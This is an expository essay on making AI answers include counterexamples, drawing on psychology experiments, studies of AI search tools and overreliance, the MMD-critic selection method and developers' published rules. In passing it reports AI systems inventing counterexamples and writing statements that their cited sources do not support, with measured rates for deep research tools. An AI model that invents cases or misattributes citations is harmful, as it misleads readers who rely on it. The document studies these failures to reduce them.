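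Someone reading an AI's answer is in the same position as those readers. She doesn't know how hard the counterexamples were to find, so she can't mistake that difficulty for evidence that few exist. People considering the opposite are usually advised to stop after a few reasons, but that advice doesn't obviously apply when an AI supplies the reasons. This conclusion is tentative because the participants read arguments from another person. The later experiments with AI-written material are a more direct test.

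Readers also lose whatever useful information the difficulty contained. Suppose that 28 of the forty firms succeeded and 12 failed. The AI shows three successes and one failure, and the reader treats them as random draws. She expects a success rate of 67% among the other firms, and the real rate among those 36 is 69%. Now suppose that the AI adds the other 11 failures, all accurately described. She should expect, by the same rule,

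$$\frac{3+1}{15+2} = 24\%$$

All 25 firms she hasn't seen succeeded. The longer list has changed her view more, as Wänke and colleagues' result would suggest, but almost entirely in the wrong direction. If the AI could search ten thousand firms instead of forty, it would find a dozen failures even more easily, and they would be even weaker evidence about the rest. A person who had to think of the failures herself might at least have noticed that she was running out of them.

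One experiment has directly compared generated and supplied reasons. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) studied people who keep believing a claim after learning that its source was false. Participants read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. Some had to write down at least three arguments of their own for the opposite conclusion, with one example to help them. The researchers gave others three such arguments and asked them to spend time considering these and to think of more. A third technique trained people to be aware of the bias, but supplying arguments worked best of the three.

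This supports the idea that an AI can usefully do the searching, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The people who received arguments also had to think about them, and the researchers' arguments may have been better than what participants could come up with themselves, an advantage that an AI with weak counterexamples might lack. The arguments were also counterarguments in the sense used earlier, so they may not have involved particular cases.

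The follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), shows why people needed more help than a correction alone. Of its 876 participants, 504 shifted their opinions towards the misinformation after reading it, and 364 of those (72%) still held a biased opinion after learning that it was false. Similarly, Brenner's students knew that they had read only one side of a legal dispute and leaned towards it anyway. Telling people that something is wrong with their evidence often leaves the belief in place, and specific contrary material gives them something to weigh against it.

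The AI could combine the two approaches by giving one counterexample and then asking the reader to think of others. This could work well if the supplied case reminds her of something she knows. But if nothing comes to mind, she may decide that the AI has already shown her the only exception, so the follow-up question would bring back the difficulty effect. Asking for one more case would be safer than asking for several. It would also help to mention that failures often go unreported, if that is true, so that she doesn't infer too much from failing to think of one.

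People also draw conclusions from how easy a text is to read. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read general-knowledge questions with their answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, in colours that were easy or hard to make out against the background. They were more confident that they would have known the answer when the text was easy to read. More generally, people tend to accept information that is easy to take in and to scrutinise information that isn't. If an AI describes each successful firm in one clear sentence and the failing firm in a long one full of figures and qualifications, the reader may trust the description of the failing firm less for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The AI should therefore write about both kinds of firm equally clearly.

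Most of these experiments measured people's judgments immediately after the exercise. Training depends heavily on the benefit lasting, because people have to remember to use the method later, in situations that may look different. Frenkel and Stark hope that law students who train as mediators will become more objective lawyers, but they leave open whether such habits last and carry over to other roles. A lasting benefit matters less when an AI supplies the counterexamples, because it can provide a new one with each answer and the reader doesn't have to remember the method. But she may never learn to look for counterexamples herself, and would then be no better prepared for an answer that came without one.

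## Ways to make an AI answer include counterexamples

An AI can supply a new counterexample with each answer only if something makes it look for one, and AI search tools often don't do this by default. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from several companies on 168 questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about public controversies. An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements in favour or no statements against. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers from "deep research" tools, which search the web in several rounds and write long reports, ranged from 54.7% (GPT-5) to 94.8% (Microsoft's Copilot).

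The test was easy to pass because an answer needed only one dissenting statement, and GPT-5's reports contained about 142 statements on average. The dissenting statement didn't have to describe a case, so the share of answers with a real counterexample was probably smaller than the share that passed.

The wording of the questions caused part of the problem. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a tool that takes this literally will list reasons why it can't. When the researchers worded the same debate in opposite ways, GPT-5's deep research gave a one-sided answer each time. A person who asks a leading question may therefore see only arguments for her own side. The companies have updated these tools since then, so the figures may be out of date.

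A developer could ask the model to think of counterexamples, have it search for them, or use a formula to pick them from a dataset.

### Asking the model for cases against its own claim

The easiest method is to send the draft answer back to the model and ask it to look for counterexamples. The model first restates its claim with clear limits, such as "most firms that cut their week to four days keep up their output", because otherwise it's unclear which cases the claim covers. It then lists cases that the claim covers but that don't fit it, and gives a source for each. Next, it discards any cases it can't confirm, along with counterarguments and contrast cases. Finally, it adds the remaining counterexamples to the answer or rewrites the claim.

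Asking the model for counterexamples requires only the model itself, so gaps in its knowledge limit the result. If it never learned about a failing firm, for example, it can't offer that firm as a counterexample, and it may invent one to satisfy the request. It may also search poorly for counterexamples.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how language models search by giving them a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and his rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six named the rule correctly on their first attempt. For every triple that agreed with their current guess, these six had tried an average of 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

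In the version for language models, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. Suppose the rule is that all numbers are even, and the model starts with 12, −36 and −36. It guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, then tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so it keeps its wrong guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because that triple fits the rule but contradicts the guess.

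The study compared eleven models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without a written reasoning stage. All eleven tested more triples that agreed with their guesses than triples that contradicted them. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Models that tested more contradicting triples also tended to solve more of the 80 puzzles.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods for people. In one, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it fitted. In the other, they asked for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. On average, the prompts raised the share of puzzles solved from 42% to 56%.

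That average matches the results for the six models that reasoned in writing before they replied. The other five solved 19% of the puzzles without help, 25% with the prompt about opposites and 13% with the prompt about two rules. One of them, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning stage, fell from 33% to 10% when it had to find two rules. A prompt to consider counterexamples therefore seems to help models that can reason about how to use it, but may confuse other models.

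This is partly encouraging for a model that must find counterexamples to its own answer. It suggests that a model may miss them because it isn't searching for them, and that a short instruction can change how it searches. The prompt about opposites was specific, like the instruction that worked on people in the capital punishment experiment. A model that has named three successful firms could follow the prompt by identifying that all three write software, then searching for a firm that does something else.

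But the game is easier than the real task in that the model learned for certain, after each test, whether the triple fitted. A model that recalls firms from memory has to supply both the firm and the result, and nobody corrects it if the result is wrong. Even with reliable feedback and a helpful prompt, the models that reasoned first failed to solve nearly half of the puzzles. The study's best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%. Newer models may do better, though they could still have the same habit.

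The puzzles' hidden rules were mostly broad, so a model's guess was often too narrow, and the model had to test triples outside the guess to find this out. An AI that says four-day weeks don't hurt output, however, is more likely to have claimed too much, so it should check more firms with four-day weeks, chosen before it knows how they did. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test case that fits a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. A model told simply to "test the opposite" might return firms that kept a five-day week, which are only contrast cases. The instruction should therefore ask for firms that shortened their week and saw output fall.

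Developers may be able to train this habit into a model so that it works without prompting. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned models on responses the models had written under the prompt about opposites, and the models then solved more puzzles without the prompt. The improvement carried over to a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The training also helped the smaller of two models correct its mistakes in mathematics. On one set of competition problems, it solved 60% instead of 33% when told its answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries. The larger model improved from 73% to 80%, which could have been chance. The researchers had not yet tested the training on ordinary question answering.

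The wording of the request can cause problems. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, varied the wording of questions such as whether small doses of MSG, a flavour enhancer, harm people. They asked some models for evidence that "supports" the view that it does, and also for evidence that "challenges" it. Such changes strongly affected the accuracy of the answers. A request for counterexamples also implies that some exist, so if the model's claim has no exceptions, the request may lead it from a correct answer towards a wrong one. The model should therefore have explicit permission to report that it found none.

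Using another copy of the model as a critic may not help. Kim and Torr warn that models with similar designs or training data can reinforce one another's mistakes when they debate. A separate model used only to oppose the answer raises further questions that are part of the regress problem.

### Searching documents for contrary cases

A search can find firms that were missing from the model's training data, and it gives the reader sources to check. The system runs several searches to test its claim. Some look for failures, such as "firms that abandoned the four-day week", and others are neutral, such as "results of four-day week trials". The system reads each document and records which firm is described, whether that firm shortened its week, and what happened to output. It also has to merge duplicates, because twenty articles may describe the same failed trial.

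Searching only for failures can't show how rare they are. If a neutral search turns up 30 firms and output fell at 6 of them, the reader gets a rough idea of how common failure is. The sample still isn't random, because search engines rank pages by popularity and relevance, and firms are keener to publicise their successes. The AI can partly make up for this by saying what it searched for and how many firms it found.

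A search can find failures only if the documents record them. A firm that quietly went back to a five-day week may never have announced it, and if nobody wrote about it, no search terms will find it. A search that finds no failing firms is therefore good evidence only if somebody would probably have reported any failures.

The system can also misreport what it finds. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured what share of the relevant statements in an answer had no support in any source the tool listed. For the deep research tools, the share ranged from 12.5% (GPT-5) to 97.5% (Perplexity). About half to four-fifths of these tools' citations supported the statements they were attached to. A language model made these judgments and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the differences between tools are too large to dismiss.

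Listing more sources did not guarantee accuracy. YouChat's deep research listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited, and 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support. GPT-5 listed 18 sources and cited all of them. A made-up failure would mislead the reader as much as a made-up success, so a system that adds counterexamples should reopen the page it cites for each one and confirm that the page describes the firm, the shorter week and the fall in output.

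### Choosing cases from a dataset by formula

If someone has already compiled a table of all forty firms, a program can choose which ones to show. The best-known method is MMD-critic, from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016). It picks typical cases, called *prototypes*, then adds *criticisms*, which are cases from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent worst.

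It starts with a score *k* for how similar two cases are. Let *n* be the number of cases *x* in the dataset, and *m* the number of prototypes *z*. The method measures how badly the prototypes match the whole dataset with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j)$$

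The first term, the average similarity within the dataset, doesn't change. The middle term makes the total smaller when the prototypes resemble the dataset, and the last term makes it larger when the prototypes repeat one another.

Suppose the forty firms are 24 offices, 12 shops and 4 call centres. To keep the sums simple, two firms of the same kind get a similarity of 1 and any other two get 0. The program adds one prototype at a time, always taking the firm that shrinks the total most. It starts with an office, which leaves a total of 0.26. Adding a shop reduces this to 0.06, and adding another office reduces it to

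$$0.460 - 2(0.500) + 0.556 = 0.016$$

Of all possible sets of three firms, two offices and a shop come closest to the real mix. Adding cases one at a time doesn't always find the best set, but Jitkrittum (2017) notes, in slides on the paper of the same title, that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible score under certain conditions.

The program now looks for the places where the prototypes fit worst. It uses the *witness function*, which compares how similar a case *x* is to the whole dataset with how similar it is to the prototypes:

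$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x,z_j)$$

For a call centre, this is 4/40 − 0/3, or 0.10. For a shop, it is 12/40 − 1/3, or about −0.03, and for an office it is 24/40 − 2/3, or about −0.07. A positive value means the prototypes underrepresent that kind of firm, and a negative value means they overrepresent it. The program picks the value furthest from zero, so its first criticism is a call centre.

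The full formula adds a term that rewards criticisms for differing from one another. Here it rules out another call centre, because the similarity score treats all call centres as identical. The next criticism would therefore be an office, a type the prototypes overrepresent. Someone who wanted to know only what the examples had left out could tell the program to ignore negative values.

This method is attractive for choosing counterexamples because anyone with the same table and settings can repeat the AI's choice. But a criticism is an unusual case, and it may not be a counterexample. The similarity score in the example used only the kind of workplace, so if output held up at all four call centres, the program would still pick one as a criticism, even though it supported the claim. When Kim and colleagues ran the program on photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white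 picture and dogs in costumes, though a costume doesn't change a dog's breed.

To find counterexamples, the program has to compare firms on whether output fell. Suppose it compares the 40 firms on that alone and picks three prototypes. If output held up at 28 firms, it will choose two successes and one failure, so the failing firm appears as a typical case, as it should when 30% of firms fail. If output held up at 38, all three prototypes will be successes. The witness function is then 0.05 for a failing firm and −0.05 for a successful one. These values are equally far from zero, so the program won't favor the failing firm unless someone sets it to ignore negative values.

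The results also depend on settings that the data doesn't determine. With ten prototypes instead of three, the program can match the original mix exactly by choosing six offices, three shops and one call centre, which leaves nothing to criticise. Real versions use a finer similarity score that falls gradually as two cases become less alike, so someone has to decide which features count and how fast the score falls. The method also needs a table of cases, which doesn't exist for most questions people ask a chatbot.

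There is little evidence that criticisms help people. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces, in which four men decided which of six groups of animals a new picture belonged to. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with the same number of random pictures. Criticisms also slowed them down, from 1.04 minutes per question with prototypes alone to 1.37. With four participants, the difference between 75% and 87.5% could easily be chance. Larger experiments have since tested answers that present both sides of a question, though not with this formula.

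### When an answer should carry counterexamples

Counterexamples can make an answer worse when the claim is well established. According to Kim and Torr, the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe. If an answer paired one study of MSG's safety with one person's headache after a meal, it would create *false balance*, giving two sides equal space when the evidence is unequal. An exception to a settled fact is more useful when it shows where the fact stops applying. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea level, but a cook in the mountains needs to know that it boils at a lower temperature there.

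Counterexamples are most useful for contested generalisations, such as the claim about four-day weeks, because the reader has no firm knowledge to rely on. The AI should give the overall numbers whenever it has them. The reader learns more from "Output held up at 28 of 40 firms" than from any choice of examples, and the examples can then show what success and failure looked like. If nobody knows the total, the AI should say so, because the reader may otherwise take one success and one failure to mean that both are equally likely.

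Some contested questions, such as whether a country should abolish the death penalty, depend partly on values. No single case can refute an opinion about what justice requires, so an answer to such a question needs opposing arguments. Counterexamples may still be relevant to factual claims in the answer, such as the claim that the penalty deters murder.

In personal advice, an AI should include even a rare counterexample if it resembles the person's own situation, as the call centre resembled the manager's. The AI may need to ask what that situation is. It should also consider what happens if the advice is wrong. A firm can drop a three-month trial of a shorter week more easily than an employee can get back a job she has resigned from, so the AI should search more carefully for people who regretted resigning before it advises someone to resign.

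Sometimes a person wants only one side. A student preparing for a debate may ask for the best cases in favour of a four-day week. Kim and Torr agree that a one-sided answer isn't always a problem if the user wants one. Because the student asked for only favourable cases, she is less likely to mistake them for typical ones.

The AI has to judge whether a claim is settled or contested, and it may get this wrong. If it treats a contested claim as settled, it will leave out counterexamples exactly where they would help most. One way around this is for the system to search for counterexamples to any general claim, including those that seem settled, before deciding which ones deserve space in the answer. This takes more time and computing power, but the search may show that the claim is contested.

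### What developers ask of their models

AI companies' published rules are mostly about viewpoints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules in an earlier edition that users can override. In its summary of an earlier edition, OpenAI says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective.

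A rule against selective emphasis is more relevant to chosen examples. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that the Spec prohibits models from steering users by emphasising some key perspectives and omitting others. On climate policy, for instance, a model should give both economic and environmental arguments. But an answer could include both and still illustrate them only with success stories. OpenAI also describes the Spec as inherently underspecified, which leaves a model plenty of room to decide whether a missing counterexample counts as selective emphasis.

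Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but avoid false balance and generally speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This is close to the distinction between contested generalisations and settled facts, although the constitution doesn't require counterexamples.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation of political even-handedness gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides. It separately checks whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether each answer acknowledges opposing views, and whether the model refuses to help. The check on opposing views is important because a model could treat both sides fairly by writing two equally persuasive and equally one-sided answers, but each user would see only one of them.

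## Experiments in which an AI showed people both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge claims more accurately when an AI argues both sides. They asked 80 people to decide whether each of 20 claims was true or false. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

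The AI was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and it worked from ten Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group read a single explanation giving the model's verdict and reasons. Another read two explanations side by side, one for each answer, without a verdict. Of the other three groups, one saw only the passages, one saw the passages and the single explanation, and one saw only the claim.

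| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

The single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, and people mostly followed it. Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. On the claims the model got wrong, people with the single explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Showing both sides raised this to 56%, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims the model got right. People were about as accurate with the Wikipedia passages as with the two explanations, but the passages took them 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the single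 explanation.

People can avoid overreliance by trusting the AI less about everything, including when it is right. Readers of the single explanation agreed with 87% of the model's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. People who saw both sides gave the same answer as the model on 73% and 44% of those claims, a gap of 29 points. They were perhaps slightly better at spotting its mistakes, but most of the change was a general drop in agreement.

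Their comments suggest that in about 42% of cases they went with the side that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both explanations gave the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. Arguing against the Neptune claim, it wrote that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". At other times it was convincingly wrong. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The explanation supporting it cited Wikipedia, although the passages ranked him fifth.

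### When showing both sides pays off

Showing both sides helps with the model's mistakes and hurts with its correct answers, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is right. Let *p* be the share of claims it gets right. People who read one explanation then have an overall accuracy of

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$$

and people who read both sides have an accuracy of

$$0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$$

Showing both sides gains 21 points when the model is wrong and loses 14 when it is right. It therefore comes out ahead when

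$$0.21(1-p) > 0.14p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < \frac{0.21}{0.21+0.14} = 60\%$$

GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims. At that rate, people would average about 76% with one explanation and 69% with both sides.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that following the AI's bad advice does three times as much harm as rejecting its good advice, as might be true for someone thinking of resigning from a job. The gain then counts three times, and the break-even point rises to

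$$\frac{3 \times 0.21}{3 \times 0.21 + 0.14} = 82\%$$

With only 16 people per group, the break-even point is also very uncertain. If the true gain were 13 points and the true loss 19, each about one standard error from the measured value, the break-even point would be 41%. If errors of the same size went the other way, it would be 76%.

The break-even point could be higher or lower for newer models, because the four accuracy figures in the formula come from GPT-3.5 and would change with a better model. So although newer models get far more than 60% of such claims right, this doesn't establish that they should never show both sides. A better model would rarely argue for the wrong side or contradict itself, so readers would lose some of their most useful clues, and showing both sides would help less. But people may also follow a more fluent model even more readily when it is wrong, which would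 leave more mistakes for the other side to prevent.

A model's accuracy also varies with the question. A model that gets 95% of Wikipedia facts right may still get half of its contested generalisations wrong, and the relevant value of *p* for those questions is then 50%.

Si and colleagues also removed the verdict when they added the opposing explanation, so some of the 14-point loss may have come from hiding a verdict that was usually right. An AI that mentions a failing firm while still saying that four-day weeks usually work might avoid that part of the loss, but it might also prevent fewer mistakes.

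### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Some researchers want the AI to leave out its verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

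Most decision-support tools present only the evidence that favors their recommendation. A tool that recommends one diagnosis, for example, may explain why it fits and why another doesn't, but it leaves out the evidence against the first and for the second. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the tool presents the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any of them. He argues that people who receive a recommendation tend to fixate on it, and that they can't over-rely on one they never see. He intends the method for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore the options. A manager's decision about whether to shorten her firm's working week would be a good example.

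Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants knew six features of each house, such as its age and location. A statistical model calculated how strongly each feature supported or opposed each price range, using a measure called the *weight of evidence*:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

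Here *x* is a feature, *h* is a price range, and *h* with a bar over it stands for the other two ranges together. Suppose there are equal numbers of houses in each range, and that 60% of high-priced houses are new, 30% of medium-priced houses and 10% of low-priced houses. Then 20% of the medium- and low-priced houses together are new, so being new is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest. Its weight for the high range is log 3, or about 1.1. By the same method, its weight is about −0.2 for the medium range and −1.5 for the low range. A new house is therefore strong evidence for a high price, slight evidence against a medium one and strong evidence against a low one.

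Some participants saw the price range the model predicted and the weights for that range. Others saw the same weights without the prediction. The evaluative AI group saw the weights for all three ranges and no prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its weights | 82% | 74% |
| The same weights, without the prediction | 59% | 54% |
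| Weights for all three ranges, without a prediction | 76% | 53% |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the weights for every range reduced agreement with its mistakes just as much, but people still accepted most of its correct predictions. They agreed with correct predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction. This looks more like better judgement than general distrust. The evaluative AI group also gave more accurate probabilities and took no longer.

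Evidence for every option doesn't help if the evidence is misleading. One house had a high price, but everyone chose medium. The weights all favoured a medium price, and some counted strongly against a high one.

### Why another test found no benefit

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants had 20 facts about each individual, including age, education and whether the person worked part-time. Kornowicz graded the estimates with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

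People who could look up evidence for and against each answer, but saw no prediction, scored 0.230. People without AI help scored 0.200, and those who saw only the model's prediction scored 0.173. The differences between the five groups could have been due to chance, but the experiment showed no sign that evaluative AI helped.

One likely reason is that the model was right more often. Le and colleagues deliberately chose houses so that their model was wrong about half of them, which rewards anything that makes people question it. In the income experiment, the model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals. The break-even calculation can also be applied roughly to the house prices. Evaluative AI reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and agreement with correct ones by 6.6, which gives a break-even point of

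$$\frac{20.6}{20.6+6.6} = 76\%$$

This is generous to evaluative AI, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction of "medium" can still choose wrongly between "low" and "high". Even so, there would be almost no overall benefit with a model that is right 75% of the time.

The house-price screen also displayed evidence by default, but people in the evaluative AI group of the income experiment had to press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group looked at both kinds of evidence for all four individuals.

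The number of possible answers also matters. With three price ranges, people who saw only the evidence about "medium" learned little about how well "low" or "high" fitted. But with two possible answers, evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence that they don't earn less. The people in Kornowicz's experiment who saw the prediction along with its evidence therefore already had both sides, and taking away the prediction gave them nothing new to consider.

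The best match for the house-price experiment is another of Kornowicz's groups, which saw all the evidence automatically and no prediction. These people scored 0.185, compared with 0.201 for those who also saw the prediction. The improvement of 0.016 is close to the 0.023 that Le and colleagues found, although the two tasks aren't strictly comparable. But each person made only four estimates, so the improvement is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. The experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Evidence for every option may help when the model is often wrong, there are several possible answers and people don't have to ask for the evidence.

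### Adding the other side to an answer

An AI that supplies counterexamples would normally still make its own claim. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them read arguments for both answers before the discussion, an idea based on Lord and colleagues' work on considering the opposite. All participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

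After the discussion, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

The arguments weakened the model's influence. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about five if they hadn't read the arguments, and by about three if they had. Someone who began at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and not detectably worse on the ones it got right.

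This is better than the 14-point loss in the experiment with Wikipedia claims, perhaps because people could still ask the model for its own answer. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for people who hadn't read the arguments. (These scores can't be compared with Kornowicz's, which use a different scale.) Recchia and colleagues explain that people who deferred to the model were confident in answers that were usually right. Reading a case for the other answer made people less sure, which with this model made their probabilities worse more often than better.

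Suggesting where to look for problems worked no better. In a follow-up, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included the exact meaning of the word for "cry". People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. An AI that tells the reader to look for firms where the four-day week failed may therefore help less than one that describes such a firm.

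### Putting the evidence within reach

If people won't search for contrary evidence, it matters how close the AI puts that evidence to its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, how certain it was, and two boxes they could open to see the documents it had relied on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

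Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the certainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A control group read no explanation. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the certainty and 36% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

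That 37-point gap is larger than any in the earlier experiments, but choosing to do more research is easier than giving the right answer. Every group could also open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. If an AI puts its counterexample behind a link, most readers may never see it.

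Explanations also reduced the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83% in the control group to between 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. A reader who has just read a neat account of why the four-day week works may likewise feel no need to open a box labelled "exceptions". Even with the boxes next to the claim, roughly a third of people did not read everything, much as in the income experiment. It would be safer to describe the failing firm in the answer itself.

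The participants who did read the documents couldn't always judge their quality. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. So a counterexample with an exact figure, such as a 7.3% fall in output, may seem more reliable than it is.

### Arguments instead of cases

None of these experiments compared an answer that gave only supporting examples with one that also gave a counterexample. Most of the evidence about two-sided answers comes from material other than examples. Si and Recchia and their colleagues used arguments, Le and Kornowicz used the weights of individual features, and Warren and colleagues used documents. The AI did show people examples in the number-rule game that Batista and Griffiths studied.

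The Wikipedia claims were either true or false, so one of the two explanations had to support the wrong answer, and readers could reject it if they found a factual error. But when an AI gives examples of three firms that did well and one that did badly, they can all be real. If they are, the reader can't reject any of them as false, and has to work out how common each result is and which firm is most like hers. Participants in these experiments did not have to do that, so the 60% break-even point doesn't show when an AI should mention a failing firm.

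Cases could work better or worse than arguments. Checking whether a firm exists and whether its output fell is easier than judging a legal argument about an unfamiliar subject, but a reader can accept every fact about the firm and still give it far too much weight. A direct test would show one group only the three successful firms and another group the failing firm as well, then compare each group's estimates of the overall success rate with the real rate.

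The measure of success would also have to change, because most of these experiments scored only whether people gave the right answer. If a reader stops believing that four-day weeks always work and starts believing that they work at most offices, her judgement has improved, but a true-or-false question wouldn't show it. It also wouldn't show whether a call centre manager had realised that the claim didn't apply to her.

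### The cost in time

In the income experiment, people took an average of 41 seconds per estimate when they worked alone or saw only a prediction, and 52 to 57 seconds when they could see evidence on both sides. The extra 11 to 16 seconds matter little for an important decision but add up for someone who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a day.

Whether showing people both sides helps them may also depend on how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and offered to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay on whether to accept. Some had a chatbot throughout, others had one only for the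 first or last third of the time, and the rest had none.

The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of valid arguments for and against the offer. Among people given 30 minutes, those who received the chatbot late wrote essays that were still lopsided, but less so than the essays of people who never had it (3.42 compared with 4.41). Both groups made just over five arguments on average. If each argument counted for one side or the other, the late group made about 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side, and the other group made about 0.4.

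The researchers had not told the chatbot to present both sides, but it often did so because of what people asked. One participant wrote his essay first, then asked whether the city should accept the offer, and received a list of pros and cons. Of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and got access to the chatbot late, 15 made their essays more balanced after it appeared. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given. Because they had already formed a view, they may have been able to see what it was missing.

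People who had the chatbot from the start were also less one-sided than those without it, but they made fewer arguments altogether, which left less room for one-sidedness. When people had only 10 minutes, those with late access wrote the weakest essays of any group, with an average score of 1.86, compared with 3.80 for early access. They had barely three minutes left to read the chatbot's answers and revise.

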